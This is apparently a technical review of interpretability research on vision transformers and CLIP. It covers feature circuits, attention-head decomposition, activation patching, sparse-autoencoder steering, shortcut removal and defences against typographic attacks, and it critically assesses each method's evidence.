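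A ViT with 196 patch tokens and a CLS token has 197 × 197 = 38,809 pairs of tokens through which one feature could affect another. Kim and colleagues average each feature's activation over all tokens and compute a single importance for each pair of features. This allows a shortcut that cuts the computation about 200-fold, to a few seconds per image. But the resulting graph doesn't show where in the image features act, or whether one feature affected another in the same patch or a different one.

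Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy, partly because of attention and the normalization of vectors between layers. Kim and colleagues extended LibraGrad, which prunes or rescales the backward paths responsible for the noise, so that the contributions of all the inputs and a bias term add up exactly to the output.

The circuit is selected one layer at a time, from the last layer back to layer 0. In the last layer, the selected nodes are the *k* that matter most to the class score. In each earlier layer, they are the *k* whose edges to the nodes already selected have the highest total importance. Previous work on language models ranked each node by its effect through all later nodes, including those outside the circuit.

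### What the scores measure

Kim and colleagues tested these circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness measures how much of the class score survives when only the circuit is left:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *C* is the circuit, *G* the full graph and ∅ an empty circuit. To measure causality, or influence inside the network, the researchers reset the circuit's nodes in one layer and calculated the average percentage drop in the activations of its nodes in later layers.

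| Score (%) | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, feature circuits | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Faithfulness, neuron circuits | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Causality, feature circuits | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Causality, random features | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |

Each score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from no features to all of them, with faithfulness capped at 100%. The 94.1% therefore does not measure the faithfulness of the small circuits that Kim and colleagues illustrate, which have three features per layer and could be much less faithful. The scores are more useful for comparing methods. Features account for the class score far better than neurons do, and in CLIP the neuron circuits are only slightly better than random neurons, which score 25.0%. Much of the gain comes from correcting the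 gradients, without which CLIP's feature circuits score 52.2%.

A third measure, completeness, is how much of the class score disappears when the circuit is removed from the network. The feature circuits score above 99% on all three models, but random features score between 78% and 90%, so this result adds little evidence for the circuits.

The causality scores are about 20 percentage points above those for random features. Kim and colleagues also re-implemented cross-layer attribution, a circuit-finding method designed for convolutional networks. Its causality scores of 57.2, 54.8 and 55.1% matched or slightly exceeded those of their own method, but its faithfulness scores were only 56.3, 41.3 and 36.7%. So a circuit can account for much more of the output without having stronger links between its layers. The causality test also resets all of a layer's circuit nodes together, so it doesn't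 check the individual edges in the diagrams.

### An apple, a tabby cat and a freight car

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a Granny Smith, a green apple that is one of ImageNet's classes. From layer 0 to layer 5, the ViT's circuit consists mainly of features for green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. A feature that fires only for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and persists to the last layer, where it contributes most of the evidence for the class. The circuit for a tabby cat similarly begins with features for fur and whiskers. Features for whiskers and a cat's eye in layer 8 contribute to a cat-face feature in layer 9, which combines with features for stripes and fur to form a tabby feature in layer 10.

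Some edges in these diagrams don't represent computations. For each feature in the apple circuit, Kim and colleagues found the feature in the next layer with the most similar direction. That feature was always in the circuit too, and at most layers the strongest edges connected these similar pairs. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, much of the circuit may just show the same information being carried forward. One exception was the step from layer 8 to layer 9, where the Granny Smith feature first appears. The error term seems to play a significant role there, so the most interesting step in the circuit depends partly on activity that the SAE did not capture.

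The same kind of circuit can expose shortcuts. Many of the freight cars in ImageNet are covered in graffiti, so a classifier can learn to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. In the ViT, the freight-car feature in layer 10 draws on layer 9 features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Kim and colleagues switched off the graffiti feature, then did the same for six other classes with known shortcuts, including bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. They chose each shortcut feature by hand after inspecting the circuit for a single image.

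They then tested how well the class score separated images of the real object from images containing only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a random image of the object scores higher than a random image of the shortcut. The mean AUC over the seven classes (mAUC) rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for SpuFix, which analyses each class's entire training set. One feature chosen from one image therefore achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's gain, which is good evidence that these features influence the ViT's decisions across many images.

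Overall ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, falling from 0.849 to 0.848, but seven classes out of 1,000 have little effect on that figure. If the whole drop of 0.1 percentage points fell on those seven, each would lose about 14 points on average, and Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy for them separately. They also knew which shortcuts to look for, and finding an unsuspected one would be a harder test.

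### The curve circuit beside its counterpart

The method can also trace the inputs to an internal feature, by setting *m* to that feature's activation instead of a class score. Kim and colleagues did this for the ViT's layer 3 feature 801, which detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 combine into a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors then combine into a curve detector in layer 2, and curve and line detectors together produce feature 801. The researchers call this circuit mechanistically similar to InceptionV1.

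In InceptionV1, researchers could read each step from the weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that different colours on the two sides of a line excite its detector, whatever the hues, while a colour change along the line inhibits it. Later curve detectors receive positive weights from earlier ones of the same orientation and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. The whole pattern of weights rotates with each curve detector's preferred orientation.

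In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned from InceptionV1's weights to build an artificial network by hand. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test of their account of the algorithm, because a serious mistake should have produced neurons that behaved differently.

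There is much less evidence from transformers. Kim and colleagues show three curve circuits, one for each model. In DINOv2 and CLIP, too, lines at different angles combine into curves. But with only one example per model, we can't check whether the inputs rotate from one curve detector to the next. They describe features combining, but no counterpart to the inhibition in InceptionV1. They report faithfulness and causality scores for class circuits but not for the curve circuits, and they report no experiments that switch off a line detector to see whether the curve detector stops responding.

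Almost any network that builds complex features from simple ones would be expected to detect contrast first, then lines, then curves. Finding this order in three transformers supports the idea that they assemble curves from similar parts, but it provides little evidence about whether they use the same algorithm.

One difference in transformers is their use of position circuits. A ViT feature for the left side of an object draws on a broad position detector, which combines sharper position detectors from layer 0. In CLIP, a feature for the background at the bottom of the picture takes input from a detector for the bottom of the picture and an object detector.

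### The missing role of attention

A vision transformer needs attention to detect a curve longer than one patch, because only attention carries information between patches, as *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) emphasizes. InceptionV1 does not have this constraint. Yet the residual replacement model skips the attention modules. Their effects enter through the gradients, but the resulting edge does not separate the effect of attention from the effect of the MLPs or from information the residual stream merely carried forward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain the functions of these modules.

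Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism in *Seeing Through Circuits*, arguing that circuits made of neurons or features show what information a network encodes, but not how it travels. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLPs. To find them, they compare a photograph with a copy in which an inpainting model has replaced the object with plausible background, then test connections one at a time and remove those that barely affect the class score. These circuits show the route information takes, but their nodes are whole heads and MLPs, without labels such as "line" or "curve".

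In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) found attention heads that could join the parts of a curve across patches. They generated images of coloured blobs, then made control images by rotating one patch of a blob's outline, which kept the patch's pixels but broke the outline. In some heads, the neighbouring patches attended to that patch much more when the outline was continuous. Such heads appeared across seven vision transformers, including supervised models, CLIP and DINOv2, mostly in the first four layers. The heads' scores were fairly consistent across blobs, open curves and objects from ImageNet, with an average correlation of 0.66.

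Tartaglini and Lepori then replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads with their averages. They measured the effect with a probe, a small classifier that uses two patches' activations to predict whether the patches belong to the same object. The probe often lost more accuracy on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, which suggests that later layers use these heads' outputs.

The heads sit in roughly the same layers as the curve circuits that Kim and colleagues traced, so they may perform the step that the residual replacement model leaves out. Neither study connects the heads to the circuits. One could test this directly by disabling the heads and checking whether the SAE's curve detectors stop responding to curves that cross patch borders but still respond to curves inside a single patch.

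## Attention heads and activation patching in CLIP and related models

The residual replacement model skips attention, but researchers can study the heads directly in CLIP's vision transformer because the vector that CLIP compares with captions is a sum that includes terms from every head. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to describe heads in words. Activation patching has been harder to adapt from language models, mainly because it requires a corrupted image and researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a minimal corruption of a photograph.

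### Splitting the output into a sum

Layers only add to the CLS token's vector, so its final value is the starting vector plus everything the attention layers and MLPs wrote to it. CLIP multiplies the total by a fixed matrix *P* to get the image vector. Multiplying each term by *P* separately gives the same result:

$$M(I)=P\mathbf z^{0}_{\text{CLS}}+\sum_{l}P\,\mathrm{MLP}^{l}_{\text{CLS}}+\sum_{l,h,i}\mathbf c_{i,l,h},\qquad \mathbf c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,\mathbf z_i^{l-1}$$

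Here $\mathbf z_i^{l-1}$ is token *i*'s vector on entering layer *l*, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention that the CLS token pays to it in head *h*, and $W^{l,h}$ is that head's fixed matrix. (The formula leaves out normalization, which Gandelsman and colleagues handle by applying each image's own rescaling to every term.)

Every term lies in the space that images and captions share, so its dot product with a caption's vector measures how much the term adds to the match between image and caption. In a simplified example with the cat photograph, the caption "a photo of a cat", two heads and two patches, head A adds 3 from the ear patch and 0 from the bonnet patch, while head B adds 1 from the ear and 2 from the bonnet. Summing over patches gives 3 for each head. Summing over heads gives 4 for the ear and 2 for the bonnet, which is a two-patch heatmap of the evidence for "cat".

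To find out which terms matter, the researchers used mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over a dataset. Doing this to the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Ablating every attention layer before the last four also made little difference. The sum includes only direct contributions, so these figures don't measure the early layers' role in building the token vectors from which the late heads copy.

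### Describing heads in words

The TextSpan algorithm labels an attention head using the head's outputs on many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the outputs, removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats.

Some heads in ViT-L's last four layers had a clear theme. The top descriptions for one head were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Descriptions for other heads were about colours, textures, numbers of objects or places. Many heads had no single theme. The labels also depend on the pool of candidate descriptions, to which the researchers added more examples of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours.

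Replacing each late head's output with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and ablating everything else, still gave an accuracy of 72.8%. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because a head in ViT-L can write to only 64 independent dimensions, and almost any 60 directions within them would preserve most of its output. The stronger evidence is that the descriptions beat random directions at every set size tested, starting from 10.

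The labels also helped remove a shortcut. Waterbirds is a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify birds on mismatched backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the heads they had labelled as location-related, then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
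|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads ablated, best of five trials | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads ablated | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

Ablating the right heads in ViT-L gained 25 points, but a lucky random choice of heads gained 10. In the largest model, accuracy on the worst group stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

Summing over heads instead of patches gave segmentation maps. The researchers scored each patch against the name of the object and applied a threshold to separate object from background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method. The outlines were drawn independently of CLIP, so this result is the firmest evidence that the terms of the sum mean what they appear to mean and that a late patch token still mostly describes its own part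 of the picture.

### Reading each patch through the classifier

An ordinary ImageNet classifier has no text encoder to supply labels, but its output layer can supply them more crudely. The patch-level logit lens from Prisma, a software library for interpreting vision models, feeds every patch token into the 1,000-way classifier that was trained on the CLS token alone. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the lens labelled the patches over the cat as cat and those over the toilet as toilet. Applying it to earlier layers showed how the prediction developed. The animal was classified as a dog at the input to block 9 and as a cat only at the input to block 10. The lens can also make clear mistakes, such as labelling the middle of a green apple a bagel.

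Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) had already tried this on the last layer across ImageNet's validation set in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, and their result is hard to square with the cat and the toilet. Single patches gave the photograph's correct class 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the CLS token. Most background patches must therefore give the main object's class too, and the researchers concluded that the last layer spreads the same information to every token. A photograph with two large objects may behave differently, but the Prisma developers showed only a handful of pictures and did not score the maps against object outlines, so it is unclear how often the lens separates objects. Ghiasi and colleagues found that activations stay local until the last layer, so maps from slightly earlier layers are probably safer to interpret.

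The same developers also report a patching experiment on a classifier. Overwriting the CLS token's output in one attention head (layer 11, head 4) changed the prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border Collie". The head gathers information from the patches over the cat's ears and face. The developers give only this one example and don't report how often the swap works for other cats and dogs. Changing this head's output was enough to change the prediction, but layer 11 is the last layer, so earlier layers may have already distinguished cats from dogs.

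### Noise as a corruption

Activation patching is harder to set up with images than with text. Swapping "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower" changes one thing in a sentence, but photographs of a cat and a collie also differ in pose, lighting, background and which patches the animal covers. Causal tracing in image generators avoids this difficulty because researchers can corrupt the prompt. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, blames the lack of good corruption methods for the slow progress of interpretability on models that combine images and text.

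Gaussian noise can corrupt any image without moving its patches. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) compared it with swapping in a different image in BLIP and LLaVA, two vision-language models that answer questions about images. Only the last MLP layers seemed to matter when they used noise, but the middle layers seemed to matter when they swapped images. The researchers consider the noise result unreliable, partly because the results from swapping agreed with those from corrupting the text and with earlier findings on language models. This is a reasonable argument for swapping, but agreement is the only check available because nobody knows independently which layers BLIP uses for this task.

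*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise. In four model families, it adds noise of three standard deviations to all the visual tokens, enough to reduce accuracy to chance. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether the type of corruption matters in Qwen3-VL-4B. It replaces the picture with random pixels, solid black or solid white, then restores the clean activations of the text tokens at every layer. For questions about relations between objects, this recovered the correct answer in about 95% of cases with all three corruptions. For recognition, it did so in 81.9% of cases with random pixels and 91.7% with black or white. All three corruptions destroy the whole picture, so their broadly similar results don't show whether a subtler change would have the same effect.

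### Swapped and edited images

NOTICE, a method by Golovanevsky and colleagues, uses pairs of photographs whose labels differ in one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model has to choose between "puppy" and "goat", and the researchers copy activations from its run on the puppy photograph into its run on the goat photograph. In BLIP, they found three attention heads with unusually large effects across three datasets. Judging by attention maps, one head links a word to the matching image patches, another attends away from those patches, and the third evens out attention that would otherwise go to a few uninformative patches.

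Swapping activations between the two photographs can give a component credit for the wrong difference. The photographs show different lawns from different angles, so a head that responds to the lawn will also have an effect. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders are robust to such variation. Positions may not match either, since an image patch that shows the puppy's ear in one photograph may show grass in the other. NOTICE avoids this by patching at the positions of text tokens, which line up, but this isn't possible in a vision transformer that has only image patches and a CLS token.

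Making the second image by editing the first keeps their image patches aligned. Rudman, for example, recolours a yellow banana purple. Golovanevsky and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a picture and got activation patching results much like those from swaps, though the repainting sometimes added extra fingers to a hand.

Żukowska and colleagues compared images with copies in which the object was painted over with plausible background. Using 128 images per class, they found circuits in a supervised ViT that kept near-perfect accuracy on the class with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best gradient-based method from language-model research needed roughly ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. Because the background is identical in both pictures, a connection that carries only background information makes no difference and drops out. The researchers intend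 this because they want circuits for objects, but it means the method would miss a classifier's reliance on background scenery. Circuits for the same class, found from different samples of images, shared 60–80% of their combined connections. One likely reason is that some connections are redundant, so when either of two is enough, the method can keep either one and discard the other.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a ViT to count black squares and rectangles in drawings. Each shape exactly fills its patches, so deleting one alters no other patches. They applied activation patching to 20 pairs of images. In early layers, copying the deleted shape's token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run raised the count from 1 to 2, as expected. In middle layers, copying the token of the other shape, which looks the same in both images, also raised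 the count to 2, so by then a patch token carries some information about the rest of the image.

They also trained probes to read the count from each kind of token. By the middle layers, a probe could read it from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, yet patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. In those final layers, probes could read the count just as accurately from the shapes' own tokens, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. Like these probes, the patch-level logit lens shows what a classifier can read from a token but not whether the network uses it. It is uncertain how far the layer pattern carries over to photographs, since this model only counted black shapes.

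Some recent studies do not need pairs of minimally different images. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the picture fixed, such as a blue strawberry, and changes whether the prompt asks for the visible colour or the usual one. Patching between the two runs finds components that affect whether the model relies on the image or on stored knowledge, but not those that process the image in both runs. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) studies image corruption itself, using 100 images for each of 15 kinds of corruption. Restoring one attention or MLP output at a time gives an upper limit on how much any repair confined to that component could achieve.

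### Mean ablation and the neurons it hides

Mean ablation is appealing for CLIP because it needs no second image. But it removes everything a component contributes, so it can't show which property mattered, and the average of thousands of outputs may be a vector that no real picture produces. Later layers can also compensate for the missing component, an effect called self-repair.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, ran into self-repair when they turned from heads to MLP neurons. A neuron's direct contribution to the output is negligible, and many neurons encode the same concept, so removing one changes little. They therefore calculated what a neuron sends to the output through the later attention heads:

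$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l',h,i}\left(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\,W^{l',h}\,\mathbf w_n\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation on token *i*, $\mathbf w_n$ is the vector it writes when active, and the sum runs over all later layers *l′*. Only the first bracket depends on the image. In layer 9 of ViT-B-32, replacing these second-order effects with their averages cut ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while ablating the same neurons in the running network left it at 52.3%. The larger drop doesn't mean that the network needs the neurons that much. It measures what they write, before later layers have a chance to compensate. The formula also ignores any influence on where later heads attend.

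Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images and lay close to a single direction, which the researchers wrote as a sparse sum of text vectors. Many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. To test the descriptions, the researchers used them to generate pictures meant to fool CLIP, such as dogs surrounded by things that share neurons with "deer". CLIP classified 22.7% of these dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when the descriptions came from random neurons. The rate was only 5% to 8% for four other pairs of classes, so the descriptions predict real mistakes but not most of CLIP's behaviour.

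### Multimodal neurons, retested

These mixed neurons contrast with the best-known finding about CLIP. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a convolutional version of the model in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. OpenAI's summary of that work, *multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. A finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". This sensitivity to writing makes typographic attacks possible. The researchers could readily interpret most of the neurons.

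This finding has been only partly retested in CLIP's transformer version. Ghiasi and colleagues found that it had neurons for abstract themes, including one for music and one for death, whereas vision transformers trained without captions had neurons for physical objects and shapes. This suggests that the abstraction comes from training on captions rather than from convolution. However, their evidence for the death neuron is a generated image and the ImageNet photographs that activate it most. This is weaker evidence than showing that a neuron responds to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words, and the images that activate a neuron most may not show what else it responds to.

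The second-order descriptions show how hard it is to distinguish polysemantic neurons from multimodal ones. The description of neuron 2914 in layer 9 includes "stretch limousine", "yacht", "cabriolet" and a pinstriped suit, but also a bullmastiff and cirrus clouds. Gandelsman and colleagues count it as polysemantic, but someone looking for multimodal neurons might overlook the dog and the clouds and call it a wealth neuron.

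CLIP often recognized photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI could not find a neuron for the city and suspected that the information was stored as a direction across many neurons. The location heads in CLIP's transformers, whose descriptions mention photographs taken in Seoul and Rio de Janeiro, are consistent with that guess but don't confirm it, because TextSpan describes every head by directions and would not have detected a single neuron that stored the location.

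## Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Many of CLIP's neurons respond to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. In 2024, researchers began training SAEs on its image encoder to separate these concepts. Hugo Fry's SAE for the CLS token had features for France, taxidermy and animals eating other animals. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's output vectors for 1.4 million images. Daujotas then edited single features and used the diffusion model Kandinsky 2.2 to turn the edited vectors back into pictures. For 88% of 200 randomly chosen features, a reviewer thought the picture clearly showed the intended change. PatchSAE, by Lim and colleagues, also shows where in an image each feature is active.

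### Steering single features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features change CLIP's output in a specific way. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of ViT-B-32, with 49,152 features for a stream of 768 dimensions. To steer a feature, they set its activation to a fixed strength on every patch. They then compared the resulting image vector with the vectors of 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word *v* for image *i* before steering and $\tilde P_i(v)$ is the probability afterwards, the feature's steerability over a set of images *I* is

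$$S_f=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{v}\left(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\right)^2$$

Suppose the probability starts out thinly spread and steering moves all of it equally onto *n* words. The score is then about *n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*. A feature that always produces "dragon" scores about 1, and one that splits the probability equally among ten words scores about 0.1.

Joseph and colleagues tested 12,000 features from layer 11 and found that 1,322 scored above 0.1. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word. The score doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores as high as one that promotes two synonyms. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the feature may have no effect on the output, may affect it only in combination with other features, or may represent something that the 5,000 words don't cover.

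In the deeper layers, about 10–15% of both neurons and features were steerable. With a quarter of the features in layer 11 (about 12,000), the researchers could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons (192). Neurons reached more words relative to their number, with one word for every four neurons compared with one for every 22 features, so the SAE helps mainly by supplying many more directions to try. Steering along 12,000 random directions would show how much the SAE's choice of directions matters.

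### Hair colour, backgrounds and written words

The same researchers used their SAEs to remove shortcuts. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, CLIP classifies faces as male or female, and blond hair is a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, the misleading cue is the background. The researchers selected features that were more active on average when the cue was present, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group. They chose the threshold for selecting features under either a strict rule, which required both overall and worst-group accuracy to improve on validation images, or a relaxed rule, which allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4%.

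| Worst-group accuracy (%), best layer | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.8 | 22.4 |
| SAE features removed, strict rule | 81.1 | 24.6 |
| SAE features removed, relaxed rule | 86.7 | 36.6 |
| Neurons removed, relaxed rule | 80.6 | 22.4 |
| Random SAE features removed, relaxed rule | 78.9 | 22.6 |

Removing the selected features worked better than removing neurons or random features, which suggests that the SAE isolates these cues better than neurons do. The strict gains are small, however. On CelebA, the strict gain is probably six of the worst group's 180 photographs, since all the figures for that group are multiples of 1/180. The researchers also tried several kinds of SAE at each layer, which gave SAE features more chances than neurons to produce a high score. On Waterbirds, even the relaxed result is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Gandelsman and colleagues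 gained 12 to 25 points on Waterbirds without an SAE, by removing attention heads from two other versions of CLIP.

The third test was a defence against typographic attacks. An attacker writes a word, such as "tiger", on an object or a photograph of something else, and CLIP can classify the picture by the word instead of by what it shows. CLIP's multimodal neurons, which respond to written words as well as objects, help explain why.

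To find the features responsible, Joseph and colleagues added words to ImageNet photographs and looked for features that became more active. They also included features that pointed in similar directions, for a total of 495 out of 49,152, and set them all to zero in the last layer. They compared this with Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix, which inserts a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text encoder.

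| Accuracy under attack (%) | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features removed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

The SAE defence lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. On its own, it beat Defense-Prefix on only one of the three datasets, by one point, so the simpler Defense-Prefix is about as good. The two are easy to combine because the SAE defence changes the image encoder, while Defense-Prefix changes the input to the text encoder. Removing features that respond to writing would presumably be a poor choice where CLIP needs to read, for instance to recognize a shop from its sign.

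### Measuring monosemanticity

Steerability doesn't show whether a feature has one meaning. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for this, based on how much the images that activate a feature resemble each other. Let $a_n$ be a feature's activation on image *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of the vectors that a different model, DINOv2, assigns to images *n* and *m*. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by activation:

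$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

Suppose a feature fires at 1 on two koala photographs with a similarity of 0.9, and at 0.5 on a hockey photograph with a similarity of 0 to both. The koala pair has a weight of 1 and the two mixed pairs have weights of 0.5 each, so the score is 0.9 divided by the total weight of 2, or 0.45. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but features that fire on few images could not then reach the reported scores near 1.

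In CLIP's ViT-L, the best neuron scored 0.01 and the best feature of the largest SAEs scored 1.00. But the average SAE feature in the last layer scored between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the type and size of the SAE. A score of 1.00 requires images with nearly identical DINOv2 vectors, so it may come from a feature that fired on a few near-duplicate images.

The comparison also puts neurons at a disadvantage. A neuron in the residual stream activates to some degree on every image, so after rescaling, nearly every pair of images counts toward its score, and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. Almost every neuron scored 0.0135. Even a neuron activated most strongly by koala images would probably have scored about the same. Part of the gap in scores between features and neurons therefore reflects sparsity rather than meaning.

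Pach and colleagues checked the score with 71 people on Mechanical Turk. Each of 1,000 questions showed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units, and three people chose the set whose images looked more alike and focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, 66% when they differed by 0.1 to 0.2, and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. The score is a good guide to large differences, but an SAE feature and a neuron typically differ by only 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers are releasing the answers as a benchmark for better measures.

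Sparser SAEs scored higher but reconstructed CLIP's activations less accurately. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31% of the variance. With 50, the average score fell to 0.07 and the SAE explained 75%.

Features from CLIP can also steer a language model that receives its images through CLIP. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between CLIP's encoder and the rest of LLaVA, then gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a "pencil" feature, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually described only those. As they lowered a "knife" feature, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils, then stopped mentioning them.

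In a broader test, the researchers asked for one-word descriptions and used CLIP to measure how similar each answer was to the images that most activated the steered feature. With the white image, steering raised the similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct pairs of ImageNet images and class names average 0.283, so steering covered about two thirds of the difference between the unsteered score and that average.

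### How many features a patch activates

An SAE for GPT-2 Small typically has 12 to 74 active features per token. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 per patch with a ReLU SAE at layer 0 of CLIP. Patches near the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the subject, had more active features than those at the edges, and this pattern persisted to the last layer.

The CLS token had few active features in early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7. For SAEs trained on MLP outputs with the same sparsity penalty, it had 3 active features in layer 0 and 31 in layer 5, compared with averages of 57 and 368 across all tokens. This is probably because the CLS token contains little information about the image until it has collected some from the patches.

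Joseph and colleagues think the difference between CLIP and GPT-2 arises because the two models process information in fundamentally different ways. A patch may simply contain more to describe than a text token. A 32-by-32-pixel patch has 3,072 numbers and can show an edge, a texture, a colour gradient and part of an object at once, whereas a text token is one entry from a fixed list. Many of these visual properties are also continuous, so an SAE may tile them, with each feature covering part of the range, as it does for curve orientation in InceptionV1.

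Another possible explanation is that CLIP represents a whole picture in few tokens. ViT-B-32 divides an image into 49 patches with 300 to 700 active features each, for a total of 14,700 to 34,300 activations per image. GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens with 12 to 74 active features each, for a total of 12,300 to 75,800 per full input. These ranges overlap, so the difference disappears if one compares whole inputs.

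But the totals match only if the text fills GPT-2's entire 1,024-token window. A 49-token passage would produce only about 600 to 3,600 activations, and there is no obvious reason to compare one photograph with 1,024 tokens of text rather than 49. Smaller patches would be a better test. ViT-B-16 divides the same photograph into 196 patches, so if the total per image is fixed, each patch should have about a quarter as many active features, or 75 to 175. If the count per patch hardly changed, the number of tokens could not be the explanation.

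The number of active features also depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. In layer 3, the SAE for MLP outputs averaged 417 active features per token and explained 78% of the variance with one sparsity penalty, but averaged 1,977 and explained 98% with another. Top-K SAEs limited to 64 features per token, which is within GPT-2's range, explained 68% to 83% of the variance in CLIP's residual stream. The SAEs trained by Pach and colleagues used about 20 features to explain 64% to 79% of the variance in the CLS token and CLIP's output vector. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 10,000 active features per image in the SAE by Daujotas, which reconstructs vectors with only 1,280 dimensions.

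A fair comparison would therefore use SAEs that reconstruct the two models' activations equally well. CLIP's patches may still need more features than GPT-2's tokens, but the ranges of 300–700 and 12–74 don't establish how many more.

### When a reconstruction improves the model

Replacing CLIP's activations with an SAE's reconstructions sometimes lowers the model's loss, even though the reconstructions lose information and so should raise it. This happened with Fry's SAE, which explained 86% of the variance, and the Prisma developers later found it with some of the SAEs in their library. Fry measured CLIP's usual contrastive loss on ImageNet photographs, with captions such as "a photo of a cat".

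This is probably because CLIP was trained on 400 million varied images, while the SAE was trained only on ImageNet. The SAE keeps the directions that vary across ImageNet and discards others, some of which may be noise for this task. A lower loss on ImageNet therefore doesn't mean the reconstruction is faithful to CLIP.

Inserting an SAE can lower a model's accuracy even on the kind of images the SAE was trained on. Qin and colleagues inserted one of the Prisma SAEs, also trained on ImageNet, into ViT-B-32. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on ImageNet and from 73.3% to 69.5% on a dataset of flowers.

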